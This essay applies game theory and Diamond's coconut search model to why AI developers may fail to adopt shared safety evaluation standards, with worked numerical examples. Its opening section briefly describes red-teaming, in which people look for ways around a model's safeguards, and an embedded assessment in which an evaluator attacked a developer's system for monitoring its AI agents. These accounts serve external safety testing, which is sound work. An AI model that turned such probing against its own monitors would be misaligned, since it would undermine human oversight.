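# Diamond's Search Model and the Adoption of Shared AI Safety Evaluation Standards

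## Shared safety tests and the idea of a coordination trap

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to behave dangerously when it has the chance. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, run these tests on their own models, mostly before release. Government institutes and independent research groups run them too. For years, each developer chose its own tests, decided how much outsiders could see, and reported the results in its own format.

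One possible explanation is that the developers are in a coordination trap, a stable state that is worse for all of them than another available stable state. A more obvious explanation is that each developer gains by staying out. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the tests work and a little game theory.

### What the tests are and who runs them

A test for dangerous capabilities usually begins with a particular harm, such as a novice getting help to make a biological weapon. The evaluator writes tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, runs the model on them, often with software tools, and scores the results. Many developers decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses some threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes these rules as if-then commitments: for example, if a model can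 meaningfully help novices with such weapons, the developer adds security measures and real-time monitoring.

The methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and audits. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, which makes models easy to compare until most of them score near the top. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model and look for ways around its safeguards. Because red-teamers adapt to each system, they can find problems that a fixed test would miss, but two red-teaming exercises are hard to compare. An audit can also examine the company that built the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of developers, defines evaluation broadly enough to include the organisations that operate AI systems.

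Developers do much of this work themselves. Among governments, the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both countries belong to a network of nine countries and the European Union. The network is trying to build internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

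Independent groups such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are also third-party evaluators. Like the government institutes, they are outside the developer and test its models or check its safety practices. What they can find depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. They typically worked through an API, a programming interface that returns the model's answers but reveals nothing about the developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when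 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

### What it takes to share a standard

A shared evaluation standard is a set of safety tests, access rules and reporting formats that several AI developers apply to their models. Adoption is a developer's decision to apply the standard. A developer does not adopt a shared standard just by hiring an auditor of its choice, because that auditor may run different tests, have access to different systems and publish different information than a rival's auditor.

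Sharing tests is difficult because two developers can put the same questions to their models and still get scores that can't be compared, if one of them allows more attempts, better tools or more careful prompts. UK AISI distinguishes between testing a model at its best and testing it as people are likely to use it, and a common standard would have to specify which of these each test is for. Red-teaming results are even harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change the outcome.

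Access matters just as much. A finding of no serious weakness is stronger evidence after three weeks inside the company than after a few days of queries through an API. The government network agrees that an evaluation report should explain its methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But when members met researchers and companies in San Diego in 2025, the participants could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. Part of the reason developers have not adopted a complete common standard may be that nobody has finished writing one.

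That can't be the whole story, because developers have also diverged on matters that they could have settled among themselves.

### The puzzle

Developers often support common commitments in public. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments, and Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support. Under a voluntary accord reached at the White House in September 2026, six companies are each to hire an external auditor and set minimum internal standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

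The resulting frameworks are similar, but they differ in how they define risk levels, how often they require evaluations and how much safety margin they leave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic had ascending "AI Safety Levels", and Nvidia, a chip maker that also trains models, had five model-risk scores. Nvidia's framework covered large-scale unlawful discrimination, which OpenAI's did not.

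Company promises about outside testing also leave each company plenty of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI as providing for it "when available and feasible". Even a specific promise can be narrowed in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

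There is some reason to think that AI companies really want a shared framework, though a sceptic could say that their support is only talk and leaves no puzzle to explain. Signing a pledge to publish one's own framework is a long way from wanting everyone to use the same one. But in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, wrote that they believed many AI companies would prefer levels of risk closer to what is best for society. They argued that competition could push companies away from those levels anyway. Even if they were right about the preference, it still matters a great deal what kind of obstacle keeps companies from acting on it.

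### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a state in which no one gains by changing their own choice, given what the others do. It is not necessarily a good one. Suppose two developers, A and B, each either adopt a shared standard or abstain. The payoffs below are invented, and larger numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they hunt together, while either can catch a hare alone.

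| Stag hunt | B adopts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A abstains | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lone adopter bears the cost of the tests and gets results that nobody can compare with anything, so it ends up with 0. If B adopts, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining, so it does best by adopting. If B abstains, A gets 0 by adopting and 2 by abstaining, so it does best by abstaining. Joint adoption and joint abstention are therefore both equilibria. Both developers prefer joint adoption but can still get stuck in joint abstention, which is called a coordination trap.

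The prisoner's dilemma below differs from the stag hunt only in what a developer gets by abstaining while the other adopts. That payoff is 6 instead of 3, perhaps because the abstainer releases its models sooner and takes customers from its more careful rival.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A abstains | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by abstaining whether B adopts (6 rather than 4) or abstains (2 rather than 0). Joint abstention is now the only equilibrium, although both developers would still be better off if both adopted.

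From the outside the two situations can look identical. In each, nobody adopts, and in each, both developers can say quite sincerely that they would be happier if everyone did. The difference shows up when expectations change. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's adopting. Using the condition that Askell and colleagues give for cooperation in general, A should adopt if the expected payoff from adopting is greater than the expected payoff from abstaining. In the stag hunt this means

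4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which holds when *p* is greater than 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival 60 percent likely to adopt will stay out, and by staying out it gives the rival a reason to stay out as well. Raise that 60 percent to 70 and the developer joins. Nothing about the cost of testing has to change. A believable announcement, or a common starting date, might be enough.

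In the prisoner's dilemma the same condition reads 4*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* > 4*p* + 2. No value of *p* satisfies it, so A would abstain even if it were certain that B would adopt. Joint adoption therefore requires a change in the payoffs. In these examples, a penalty of more than 2 for abstaining would produce joint adoption in both games, whereas reassurance works only in the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues point out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They add that when the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, so the two games differ most when the players decide only once.

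Summits and joint pledges could do a lot of good if the developers are in a stag hunt, because they would make each company more confident that the others will test too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same pledges will lead to little testing unless something else changes what the companies stand to gain or lose.

### Why a shared benefit is not enough

Low adoption is not necessarily a coordination trap, even if every developer gains when others adopt. Cooper and John (1988) explain why in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, a paper on how whole economies get stuck at low activity, by separating two kinds of interaction that people often confuse.

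A spillover is an effect of one player's action on another player's payoff. It is an externality if the player causing it ignores it when choosing what to do. Under strategic complementarity, when one player does more, the others gain more from doing more, which affects their best choice. Under strategic substitutability, when one player does more, the others gain less from doing so.

The prisoner's dilemma above has a large spillover but no complementarity. B's adoption raises A's payoff by 4 whatever A does, from 0 to 4 if A adopts and from 2 to 6 if A abstains. But adopting lowers A's payoff by 2 whether or not B adopts, so B's decision gives A no additional reason to adopt. In the stag hunt, by contrast, adopting lowers A's payoff by 2 if B abstains and raises it by 1 if B adopts. This difference is the complementarity that makes the second equilibrium possible.

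Cooper and John state this for actions that come in degrees, such as how much effort to put into testing. Write *V*(*e*ᵢ, *e*) for the payoff to player *i* from choosing effort *e*ᵢ when everyone else chooses *e*. There is a positive spillover if *V* rises as *e* rises, with *e*ᵢ held fixed. There is complementarity if a rise in *e* increases the return to a little more *e*ᵢ; in calculus, if the cross-derivative *V*₁₂ is positive. They prove that a game of this type can have several symmetric equilibria, in which all players do the same thing, only if it has strategic complementarity over some range. (Without complementarity a game can still have several lopsided equilibria, for instance where one player adopts and the other relies on it, but that is a different problem from everyone's being stuck together.)

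Even complementarity may not be enough to produce more than one equilibrium. Suppose that the lone abstainer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 instead of 6. A then loses 2 by adopting if B abstains and 1 if B adopts. B's adoption makes adopting less unattractive to A, so there is complementarity, but A still abstains in both cases and there is still just one equilibrium. Cooper and John show that when effort comes in degrees, there can be multiple equilibria only if, somewhere along the range, a player matches an increase by all the others at least one for one. If the others each add ten hours of testing and the remaining developer adds five, the increases die out and everyone returns to a single equilibrium.

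The race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe seems to involve complementarity in safety spending, because when one company cuts its spending to move faster, its rivals have more reason to cut theirs. But the race they describe has only one equilibrium, at the bottom, so better expectations alone would not get companies out of it.

Cooper and John show that if there are several symmetric equilibria and spillovers are positive throughout, all players prefer the equilibria with higher activity. They call it a coordination failure when players remain at a lower one because no single player gains by moving alone. An AI developer's statement that it would welcome universal adoption is therefore evidence of a spillover and little else. Stronger evidence of a coordination trap would be that expecting others to adopt makes a company more willing to adopt, by enough that it would actually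 do so.

In 1982, the American economist Peter Diamond published a model in which people produce goods only if they expect to find someone to trade with. The same economy can therefore settle at low or high activity, depending on what people expect. If a safety standard becomes more worthwhile to each developer as more of the others apply it, adoption could stay low because developers expect it to, even if they would all prefer it to be high.

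## How Diamond's model produces several equilibria

Diamond's model describes an economy in which it takes time to find someone to trade with. *Aggregate Demand Management In Search Equilibrium* (Diamond 1980), the working paper behind the 1982 article, leaves out almost everything else, including money, credit, a capital market and any differences between people.

Diamond pictured the economy as an island where people walk along the beaches examining palm trees. Every bunch of coconuts has the same number of nuts, but some bunches hang higher than others, so a given tree may or may not be worth climbing. A taboo forbids people to eat nuts they have picked themselves, so anyone who has picked some must carry them around until they meet someone else with nuts. The two swap, eat, and go back to looking at trees. The taboo represents the fact that people in modern economies consume very little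 of what they themselves make.

Whether a person climbs a tree therefore depends on how many other people they expect to be climbing theirs. Diamond needed only a few symbols to express this mathematically.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | rate at which a person without goods finds projects | how often a stroller comes across a tree with nuts |
| *c* | cost of a project | effort of the climb |
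| *G*(*c*) | share of projects that cost *c* or less | share of trees no taller than a given height |
| *y* | value of consuming one unit of output | pleasure of eating a bunch |
| *e* | share of people holding goods | share of islanders carrying nuts |
| *b*(*e*) | rate at which a holder meets a trading partner | how often a carrier meets another carrier |
| *r* | rate at which people discount the future | impatience |

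A rate of *a* means that in a short interval d*t* a person finds a project with probability *a* d*t*, so the average wait is 1/*a*. Costs vary between projects, and a person sees a project's cost before deciding whether to take it on. People can carry only one unit at a time, and can't start another project until they have traded it away. Traders therefore always swap one unit for one unit, so Diamond doesn't need a theory of bargaining.

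The important assumption is that *b*(*e*) is zero when nobody holds goods and rises as more people hold them. In the working paper, people meet at random at a constant rate, but they trade only if the other person also has something to sell. If twice as many people carry nuts, each carrier waits half as long to trade. The numerical examples below use the simplest form of this case, *b*(*e*) = *e*. Economists still argue about whether real markets work this way. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Diamond's Nobel prize, acknowledges this debate.

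### Counting the people with something to trade

Diamond calls people with goods "employed" and people without them "unemployed", although his employed people are not so much working as trying to sell. Let *c*∗ be the highest cost that people are willing to pay for a project. The share of people holding goods then changes at the rate

*ė* = *a*(1 − *e*)*G*(*c*∗) − *e* *b*(*e*).

The first term is the flow of people into trading. A share 1 − *e* of the population has no goods. Each of these people finds projects at rate *a*, and a fraction *G*(*c*∗) of the projects have production costs low enough to accept. The second term is the flow out of trading. A share *e* of the population is looking for partners, and each person in this group finds one at rate *b*(*e*).

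In a steady state the two flows are equal and *e* stays put. With *b*(*e*) = *e*, this means that *e*² = *aG*(1 − *e*), where *G* is short for *G*(*c*∗). Banisch and Olbrich (2016), in *The Coconut Model with Heterogeneous Strategies and Learning*, give the solution as

*e* = (*aG*/2) × [√(1 + 4/(*aG*)) − 1].

If *a* = 1 and people accept every project, *e* settles at 0.618. If they accept only one project in ten, it settles at about 0.27. A 90 percent cut in acceptance reduces the number of traders by only a little more than half, because the remaining traders take longer to find each other and so stay in the pool longer. Their average wait rises from 1.6 units of time to 3.7. The volume of trade, which is *e*² here, falls by about four fifths.

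This equation takes *c*∗ as given. But how high a tree is worth climbing depends on how long one will have to carry the nuts, which depends on *e*.

### Deciding whether a project is worth its cost

Let *W*ₑ be the value of being in the position of someone with goods, counting everything that person can expect to gain and pay in the future, and let *W*ᵤ be the same for someone without goods. In a short interval d*t*, a holder of goods meets a partner with probability *b* d*t*, gets *y*, and becomes a person without goods. Otherwise the holder is in the same position a moment later, and that position is worth slightly less today because of discounting. In a steady state this gives

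*W*ₑ = *b* d*t* (*y* + *W*ᵤ) + (1 − *b* d*t*)(1 − *r* d*t*)*W*ₑ.

Dropping the tiny term in d*t*² and rearranging leaves

*rW*ₑ = *b*(*y* + *W*ᵤ − *W*ₑ).

This resembles the arithmetic of a bond. The left side is the return that would just satisfy an investor with discount rate *r*, and the right side is what the position actually yields: a chance *b* per unit of time of eating *y* and changing status. The equation for someone without goods follows in the same way. Writing every integral over costs up to *c*∗,

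*rW*ᵤ = *a* ∫ (*W*ₑ − *W*ᵤ − *c*) d*G*(*c*).

At rate *a* this person finds a project and, if it is cheap enough, pays *c* to move from the second position to the first. Such a move is worth making whenever *c* is no greater than *W*ₑ − *W*ᵤ. The cutoff is therefore *c*∗ = *W*ₑ − *W*ᵤ. Subtracting one value equation from the other gives

*rc*∗ = *b*(*y* − *c*∗) − *a* ∫ (*c*∗ − *c*) d*G*(*c*),

and collecting the terms in *c*∗ produces Diamond's second equation:

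*c*∗ = [*by* + *a* ∫ *c* d*G*(*c*)] / [*r* + *b* + *aG*(*c*∗)].

The formula makes the cutoff *c*∗ a weighted average of three numbers. The value of eating, *y*, has weight *b*, the average cost of the projects that people accept has weight *aG*(*c*∗), and zero has weight *r*. A higher *r*, which means more impatience, therefore lowers the cutoff.

The higher the cost of other projects, the higher the cost someone will accept for this one, because a person who turns down a project will probably take on another before long. Taking the present project saves a lot if its replacement is likely to be expensive. There is much less reason to take an expensive project now if a cheap one is likely to follow, especially since someone still holding a good from one project cannot take another. This makes a low but positive level of activity possible later on.

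### Why the two curves can cross more than once

An equilibrium is a pair (*e*, *c*∗) that satisfies both equations, so people choose the best cutoff given the number of traders, and their choices keep that number constant. The graphs of both equations slope upward.

The cutoff rises with the number of traders. Differentiating the second equation gives

d*c*∗/d*e* = *b*′(*e*)(*y* − *c*∗) / [*r* + *b*(*e*) + *aG*(*c*∗)].

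Since people discount the future, nobody pays as much for a project as its output will be worth at some later date, so *y* is greater than *c*∗. The other factors are positive as well. More traders means a shorter wait, and a shorter wait makes taller trees worth climbing. (If *b* did not depend on *e*, the slope would be zero and this whole mechanism would disappear.)

The number of traders also rises with the cutoff. According to the lecture notes *Diamond's coconut model* (2015), the slope of the steady-state relationship is

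d*e*/d*c*∗ = *a*(1 − *e*)*g*(*c*∗) / [*b*(*e*) + *e* *b*′(*e*) + *aG*(*c*∗)],

where *g* is the density of costs, roughly the share of projects with costs close to *c*∗. The slope is large where a small rise in the cutoff brings in many new projects. Over a range where there are no projects to bring in, it is zero.

Two rising curves can cross several times, but they don't have to. Cooper and John illustrate this with a one-round version of the model. Each person gets one project and then meets one other person, and unsold goods spoil. The best cutoff is the value of consumption multiplied by the chance that the other person has produced. If costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of consumption, raising everyone else's cutoff raises one's own best cutoff by the same amount, and every cutoff is an equilibrium. If costs instead bunch around a middle value, there are three equilibria.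 In one, nobody produces, in another, everybody does, and in the third, some people do.

In Diamond's model, one crossing is always at *e* = 0. If nobody carries nuts, then *b* = 0, nuts can't be traded for anything, and no climb is worth making. So nobody climbs, and *e* stays at zero. Each islander is choosing rationally, having correctly predicted that there will be no one to trade with.

Howitt's *Coordination Failures* (2001) describes a similar process in an ordinary economy. Firms expect customers to be hard to find, so they recruit less. Workers then have more trouble finding jobs, incomes fall, and customers do become hard to find. Cutting prices doesn't help much, because the firms' problem is the high cost of selling their goods rather than the price of the goods.

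Which equilibria would last depends on what people expect when the economy is not in a steady state. Diamond's simplest assumption is that they expect the current level of employment to be permanent. The second equation then gives the cutoff for the current *e*, and the first determines whether *e* rises or falls. An equilibrium is stable if *e* returns to it after a small disturbance.

Under this assumption, shutdown is stable as long as even the easiest project takes some effort. Suppose a few people arrive on the idle island with nuts. The expected wait for a trading partner is too long to justify even the easiest climb, so they gradually trade with each other and nobody replaces them. If the easiest project takes effort *c*ₘ, production starts only when *b*(*e*) exceeds *rc*ₘ/(*y* − *c*ₘ). The equilibrium with the highest employment is also stable, and when there are three equilibria,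 the middle one is unstable.

### An economy with one kind of project

Suppose every project costs 0.8 and yields a good worth 1. Let *a* = 1, *b*(*e*) = *e* and *r* = 0.05. Since all projects cost the same, people take either all of them or none, unless they are indifferent.

A person who will get something worth 1, and who gets it at rate *e*, has a prospect worth *e*/(*e* + 0.05) today. With 10 percent of the islanders carrying nuts, that comes to 0.67, which doesn't cover the cost of the climb. With 30 percent it comes to 0.86, which does. The break-even point is where

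*e*/(*e* + 0.05) = 0.8, or *e* = 0.2.

At that point people who accept a project only break even, so waiting for the next one has no further benefit. *Diamond's coconut model* has the general formula. If *b*(*e*) = *βe*, the break-even share is *rc*/[*β*(*y* − *c*)].

This economy has three equilibria. At *e* = 0, nobody climbs. At *e* = 0.618, everybody climbs every tree they find, and the cutoff is 0.85, above the cost of 0.8. Between them, at *e* = 0.2, people are indifferent between climbing and not climbing, and *e* stays constant if they climb 5 percent of the trees they find.

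The islanders have no reason to choose 5 percent in particular, and a small disturbance can end this balance. If 19 percent of them carry nuts, nobody climbs. The carriers trade with each other more and more slowly, and their share halves in a little over five units of time. If 21 percent carry nuts, everyone climbs the next tree they find, and the share starts to rise at about 0.75 per unit of time. So 0.2 is the critical mass, the level of participation above which joining pays and participation grows by itself.

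The high equilibrium exists only if people are patient enough. When the discount rate *r* rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the break-even share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the share settles at only 0.618 even if everyone climbs every tree. At that level, a climb that takes 0.8 units of effort brings nuts worth about 0.78, so people stop climbing and the economy shuts down from any starting point. The high equilibrium disappears once *r* passes about 0.155, so an idle island above that rate is no longer in a coordination trap.

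The trap in this economy is also more extreme than one would expect from most accounts of Diamond's model. The stable states are full activity and no activity. Spreading the costs out a little doesn't necessarily change this. With costs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, a consumption value of 0.6 and sufficiently patient islanders, Banisch and Olbrich also got a shutdown, a busy state and an unstable point in between. A shutdown is not much like a recession, in which most people keep working and trading. The model needs something more to produce an economy stuck at low but positive activity.

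### An economy that gets stuck at a low level

This requires uneven costs. Everything else stays as before, with *r* = 0.05, but 10 percent of the projects now cost 0.1 and the other 90 percent cost 0.8. There are now a few short trees, many tall ones, and none in between.

If people climb only the short trees, the employment equation gives *e* = 0.27. To find out whether they would really leave the tall ones alone, put this number into the cutoff formula. The rate of meeting partners is 0.27, people accept projects at a rate of 0.1, and the accepted projects cost 0.1 each, so

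*c*∗ = (0.27 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.05 + 0.27 + 0.1) = 0.28/0.42 ≈ 0.67.

A tall tree costs 0.8, so people refuse it, and their refusal keeps *e* at 0.27.

But 0.27 is above the critical mass of 0.2 in the previous economy, where people were willing to put in an effort of 0.8 to climb a tree. The wait for a partner is the same, but passing up a tall tree is now a better option. On the island with only tall trees, someone who walked past one could look forward only to another just like it. Here, they will sooner or later find a short one, which they can climb only if they aren't already carrying nuts, so keeping their hands free is now valuable.

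Now suppose that people climb everything. The share holding goods is 0.618, as before. The average cost of a project is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73, and people accept all of them, so

*c*∗ = (0.618 × 1 + 1 × 0.73) / (0.05 + 0.618 + 1) = 1.348/1.668 ≈ 0.81.

This is just above 0.8, so people accept the tall trees. Both patterns of behaviour are therefore equilibria of the same economy, with the same trees and preferences, and the second has about five times as much trade.

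Setting the cutoff equal to 0.8 gives the barrier between them:

(*e* + 0.01) / (*e* + 0.15) = 0.8, or *e* = 0.55.

A similar calculation for the short trees gives a barrier of about 0.006 between shutdown and the low state. Altogether there are five equilibria.

| Share holding goods | Cutoff | Which projects people accept | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | returns |
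| 0.006 | 0.10 | a very small fraction of the cheap ones | moves away |
| 0.27 | 0.67 | all the cheap ones | returns |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | all the cheap ones and about 64% of the expensive ones | moves away |
| 0.618 | 0.81 | all | returns |

The gap in costs holds the economy at 0.27. Suppose extra carriers arrive and raise the share to 0.4. Trading becomes easier and the cutoff rises to about 0.75, but no trees cost between 0.67 and 0.75, so the higher cutoff leads to no extra climbs. The extra carriers trade their nuts away, and the share drifts back. It falls even from 0.5, where there are almost twice as many traders as in the low state. At 0.56 people start to climb the tall trees, and the share keeps rising until it reaches 0.618.

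Shutdown is still an equilibrium, but it is now very fragile, because the short trees become worth climbing before even one islander in a hundred is carrying nuts. In practice, the relevant equilibria are the low and high states.

The high equilibrium in this example is sensitive to the numbers chosen. At that equilibrium, the net gain from climbing a tall tree is less than 0.01. The equilibrium would disappear if *r* were 0.07 instead of 0.05, or if 12 percent of the trees were short instead of 10 percent. The higher *r* would leave the low equilibrium unchanged, so nobody could tell from the number of carriers alone whether the island was in a trap.

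More low-effort projects can also eliminate the high equilibrium, which is a little surprising. In Diamond's model, these projects support a minimum level of activity, but they also make people choosier about all other projects.

### What people expect

So far the islanders have assumed that tomorrow will be like today, which is strange when they can see the number of traders rising or falling. In *Rational Expectations Business Cycles in Search Equilibrium*, Diamond and Fudenberg (1989) instead assumed that people correctly foresee the economy's whole future path. From some starting points, there are then two equilibrium paths, which lead to different steady states. With some parameters, the economy can even cycle forever, although nothing about the trees or the people changes.

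Suppose the economy with one kind of project starts from shutdown, and everyone comes to believe that everyone else will climb every tree from now on. If they are right, the share of carriers will pass 0.2 within about a quarter of a unit of time and 0.5 within one unit. Nuts picked at the beginning are then worth about 0.82, which is more than the 0.8 they cost. The belief is therefore self-fulfilling, and the island can leave the trap without help. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, from any starting share up to about 0.5. The critical mass of 0.2 matters only if people extrapolate from what they currently see.

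Optimism is much less powerful in the economy with two kinds of project. Suppose the economy is in the low state, with a share of carriers of 0.27, and everyone comes to believe that all trees, tall and short, will be climbed from now on. Even if everyone else acted on this belief, nuts picked at the start would be worth only about 0.79. Climbing a tall tree right away would mean a loss, so people wouldn't do it and the belief would turn out to be wrong. Optimism could move the economy upward only if the share of carriers had first reached about 0.46, and some people would have to climb at a loss to get it there. So even when a trap exists because of what people expect of each other, changing those expectations may not be enough to end it.

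Howitt objects that models like this one don't explain which equilibrium an economy will reach, or whether it will reach one at all. If the same starting point can lead to boom or bust, the effect of any change is hard to predict, because the change might also tip the economy from one equilibrium to the other. He also finds it odd to suppose that people can coordinate well enough to forecast each other's behaviour correctly, yet can't manage the apparently simpler task of agreeing on the better outcome.

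One way to make progress is to replace the perfect forecasts with learning. Banisch and Olbrich simulated an island of 100 people who each estimated the value of having nuts and of not having them. After each step, people updated their estimates from their own climbs and trades and set their cutoffs accordingly. Banisch and Olbrich started the simulation from hundreds of combinations of cutoffs and shares of people carrying nuts.

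With a discount rate of 0.1, almost all of these starting points led to the busy state, and the island shut down only if people began with extremely pessimistic estimates. With a rate of 0.2, the island shut down more easily. It did so when the initial cutoff was below about 0.316, barely above the cost of the easiest climb, unless enough people already had nuts. In that case, they soon traded them and learned from this that nuts were worth having.

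This is fairly good evidence that a shutdown is hard for learning islanders to fall into, at least if they are patient. It is weaker evidence about a low but positive trap, because no such trap existed with costs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. There is some reason to expect such a trap to be harder to unlearn. People at 0.27 trade all the time and have a good idea of what nuts are worth. If one of them climbed a tall tree as an experiment, the cost of 0.80 would exceed the nut's value of 0.67, and they would probably not do it again.

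## Why activity is too low, and what the result depends on

In the low state, an islander who climbs a tall tree spends 0.80 in effort to get nuts worth 0.67. The climber loses, but the other carriers now have one more person to trade with, so each of them waits slightly less. This benefit to other traders is called a thick-market externality. Islanders ignore it when they choose which trees to climb, so they climb too few.

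### What one more carrier is worth

Diamond isolated the effect in a static version of the model, in which people produce once and trade once. In this version only, let *y* be the amount each person produces, *f*(*y*) the effort it takes, and *p*(*y*) the chance of selling a unit when everyone produces *y*. One person's output is too small to affect *p*, so each person produces until the effort of a little more equals the chance of selling it:

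*p*(*y*) = *f*′(*y*).

If everyone raises output together, the chance of a sale rises too. Each person's payoff is *y* *p*(*y*) − *f*(*y*), which is highest where

*p*(*y*) + *y* *p*′(*y*) = *f*′(*y*).

The additional term, *y* *p*′(*y*), is the increase in everyone else's sales from one person's extra output. Suppose that *p*(*y*) = *y*, for outputs up to 1, and that producing *y* takes effort of 2*y*³/3. If people produce at all, and each chooses output individually, they settle at 0.5 and get a payoff of about 0.17. If they all produced 1, they would each get about 0.33. Nobody would choose 1 individually, because the last bit of output takes twice as much effort as it returns to the person producing it.

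The same comparison works in the full model, where *y* is again the pleasure of eating a bunch. The cutoff *c*∗ is what it is worth to a person to be carrying nuts. The value of one more carrier to the whole island is

[(*b* + *e* *b*′)*y* + *a* ∫ *c* d*G*(*c*)] / [*r* + *b* + *e* *b*′ + *aG*(*c*∗)],

which is the cutoff formula with *b* + *e* *b*′ in place of *b*. The new carrier trades at rate *b*, and the others together trade more often by *e* *b*′. When *b*(*e*) = *e*, these two amounts are equal, so half of the extra trade goes to other people.

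In the economy with two kinds of project, one more carrier in the low state is worth 0.67 to that person and just under 0.80 to the island as a whole. In the high state, the values are 0.81 and 0.86. Even the better equilibrium can therefore have too little activity. If a few trees in that state each took effort worth 0.84 to climb, nobody would climb them, although the islanders as a group would gain if someone did.

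Diamond showed that at any equilibrium with some production, a small permanent rise in everyone's cutoff makes everyone better off, provided that there are trees near the cutoff. Climbing a tree that takes slightly more effort than the original cutoff loses the climber almost nothing, while every carrier gains from the shorter wait. At shutdown, a small rise does nothing because the cutoff is zero and even the easiest tree takes more effort than a slightly higher cutoff would allow. A small rise also does nothing in the low state of the two-project economy, where no tree takes just over 0.67 in effort, so in both cases the island needs a large rise.

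A large push also takes a lot of effort at the start. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a steady state isn't necessarily inefficient just because another is better, since to reach the better one people would first have to produce a lot while trading partners were still scarce. In the two-project economy, all future consumption minus all future effort, discounted to today, comes to 1.31 per person if the island stays in the low state and 2.06 if it is already in the high state. An island that starts in the low state and begins to climb every tree gets 1.77, so the move is well worth making even counting the bad early period.

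### Paying people to climb

Diamond's remedy is a subsidy to production. Suppose the government pays *s* to anyone who takes on a project, and funds this with a tax that people owe whether or not they take one on. People then accept any project that costs no more than *W*ₑ − *W*ᵤ + *s*.

In the low state, where 27 percent of people carry nuts, the cost of a tall tree exceeds the cutoff by 0.13. A subsidy of 0.13 per project would make tall trees worth climbing if the government could limit it to them. If the subsidy also covers short trees, it has to be about 0.175, because it makes short trees more attractive too and gives people more reason to wait for one.

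The share of carriers passes 0.55 about 0.8 units of time after everyone starts climbing every tree. From then on, the tall trees are worth climbing without help, so the government can stop paying. By that time it has spent about 0.08 per islander, less than a tenth of the pleasure of eating one bunch. Each islander gains roughly 0.45 from the move.

These figures assume that people expect the current number of carriers to last. If everyone were confident that everyone else would start climbing, nuts picked at the start would be worth 0.79, which is just short of what is needed to get people to climb. A subsidy of about 0.02 would then be enough, much less than is needed without that confidence.

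Getting out of a complete shutdown is harder. On the island where every tree costs 0.8 to climb, nuts are worthless to people who expect nobody else to have any, so the government must subsidize the first climbs by the full 0.8. The subsidy needed falls to about 0.13 when a tenth of the islanders carry nuts, and to zero when a fifth do.

### When more traders don't mean quicker trades

These results all require *b* to rise with *e*. If *b*(*e*) = *e*, twice as many carriers make four times as many trades, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Under constant returns, twice as many carriers make only twice as many trades, so each waits as long as before.

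Constant returns might hold if all the carriers went to one marketplace, where finding a partner took the same time however many people came. Then *b* would be a fixed number, *b*′ would be zero, and the thick-market term *e* *b*′ would vanish, so the cutoff would no longer depend on what other people did. In the two-project economy, people would climb the tall trees if *b* was above 0.55 and leave them alone if it was below, and there would be only one equilibrium in either case. The economy also couldn't get stuck in shutdown, because a few carriers could trade as quickly as many.

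Diamond knew how much depended on this. *The Integration of Search in Macroeconomics* (Danthine and De Vroey, 2016), a history of attempts to build search into models of the whole economy, describes a 1979 paper in which Diamond and Eric Maskin worked with both cases. It also quotes Diamond's later acknowledgement that, without the trade externality, a search model must behave like a classical market.

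The best evidence on returns to scale comes from the labour market, where governments count both job seekers and vacancies. Economists estimate a matching function, *M* = *m*(*U*, *V*), which gives the number of hires *M* from the number of unemployed workers *U* and vacancies *V*. They usually measure the percentage rise in hires when *U* or *V* rises by 1 percent. If the two figures sum to 1, returns are constant. Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, surveyed these estimates for the United States, Israel, Australia and much of Europe, and concluded that constant returns describe the labour market well.

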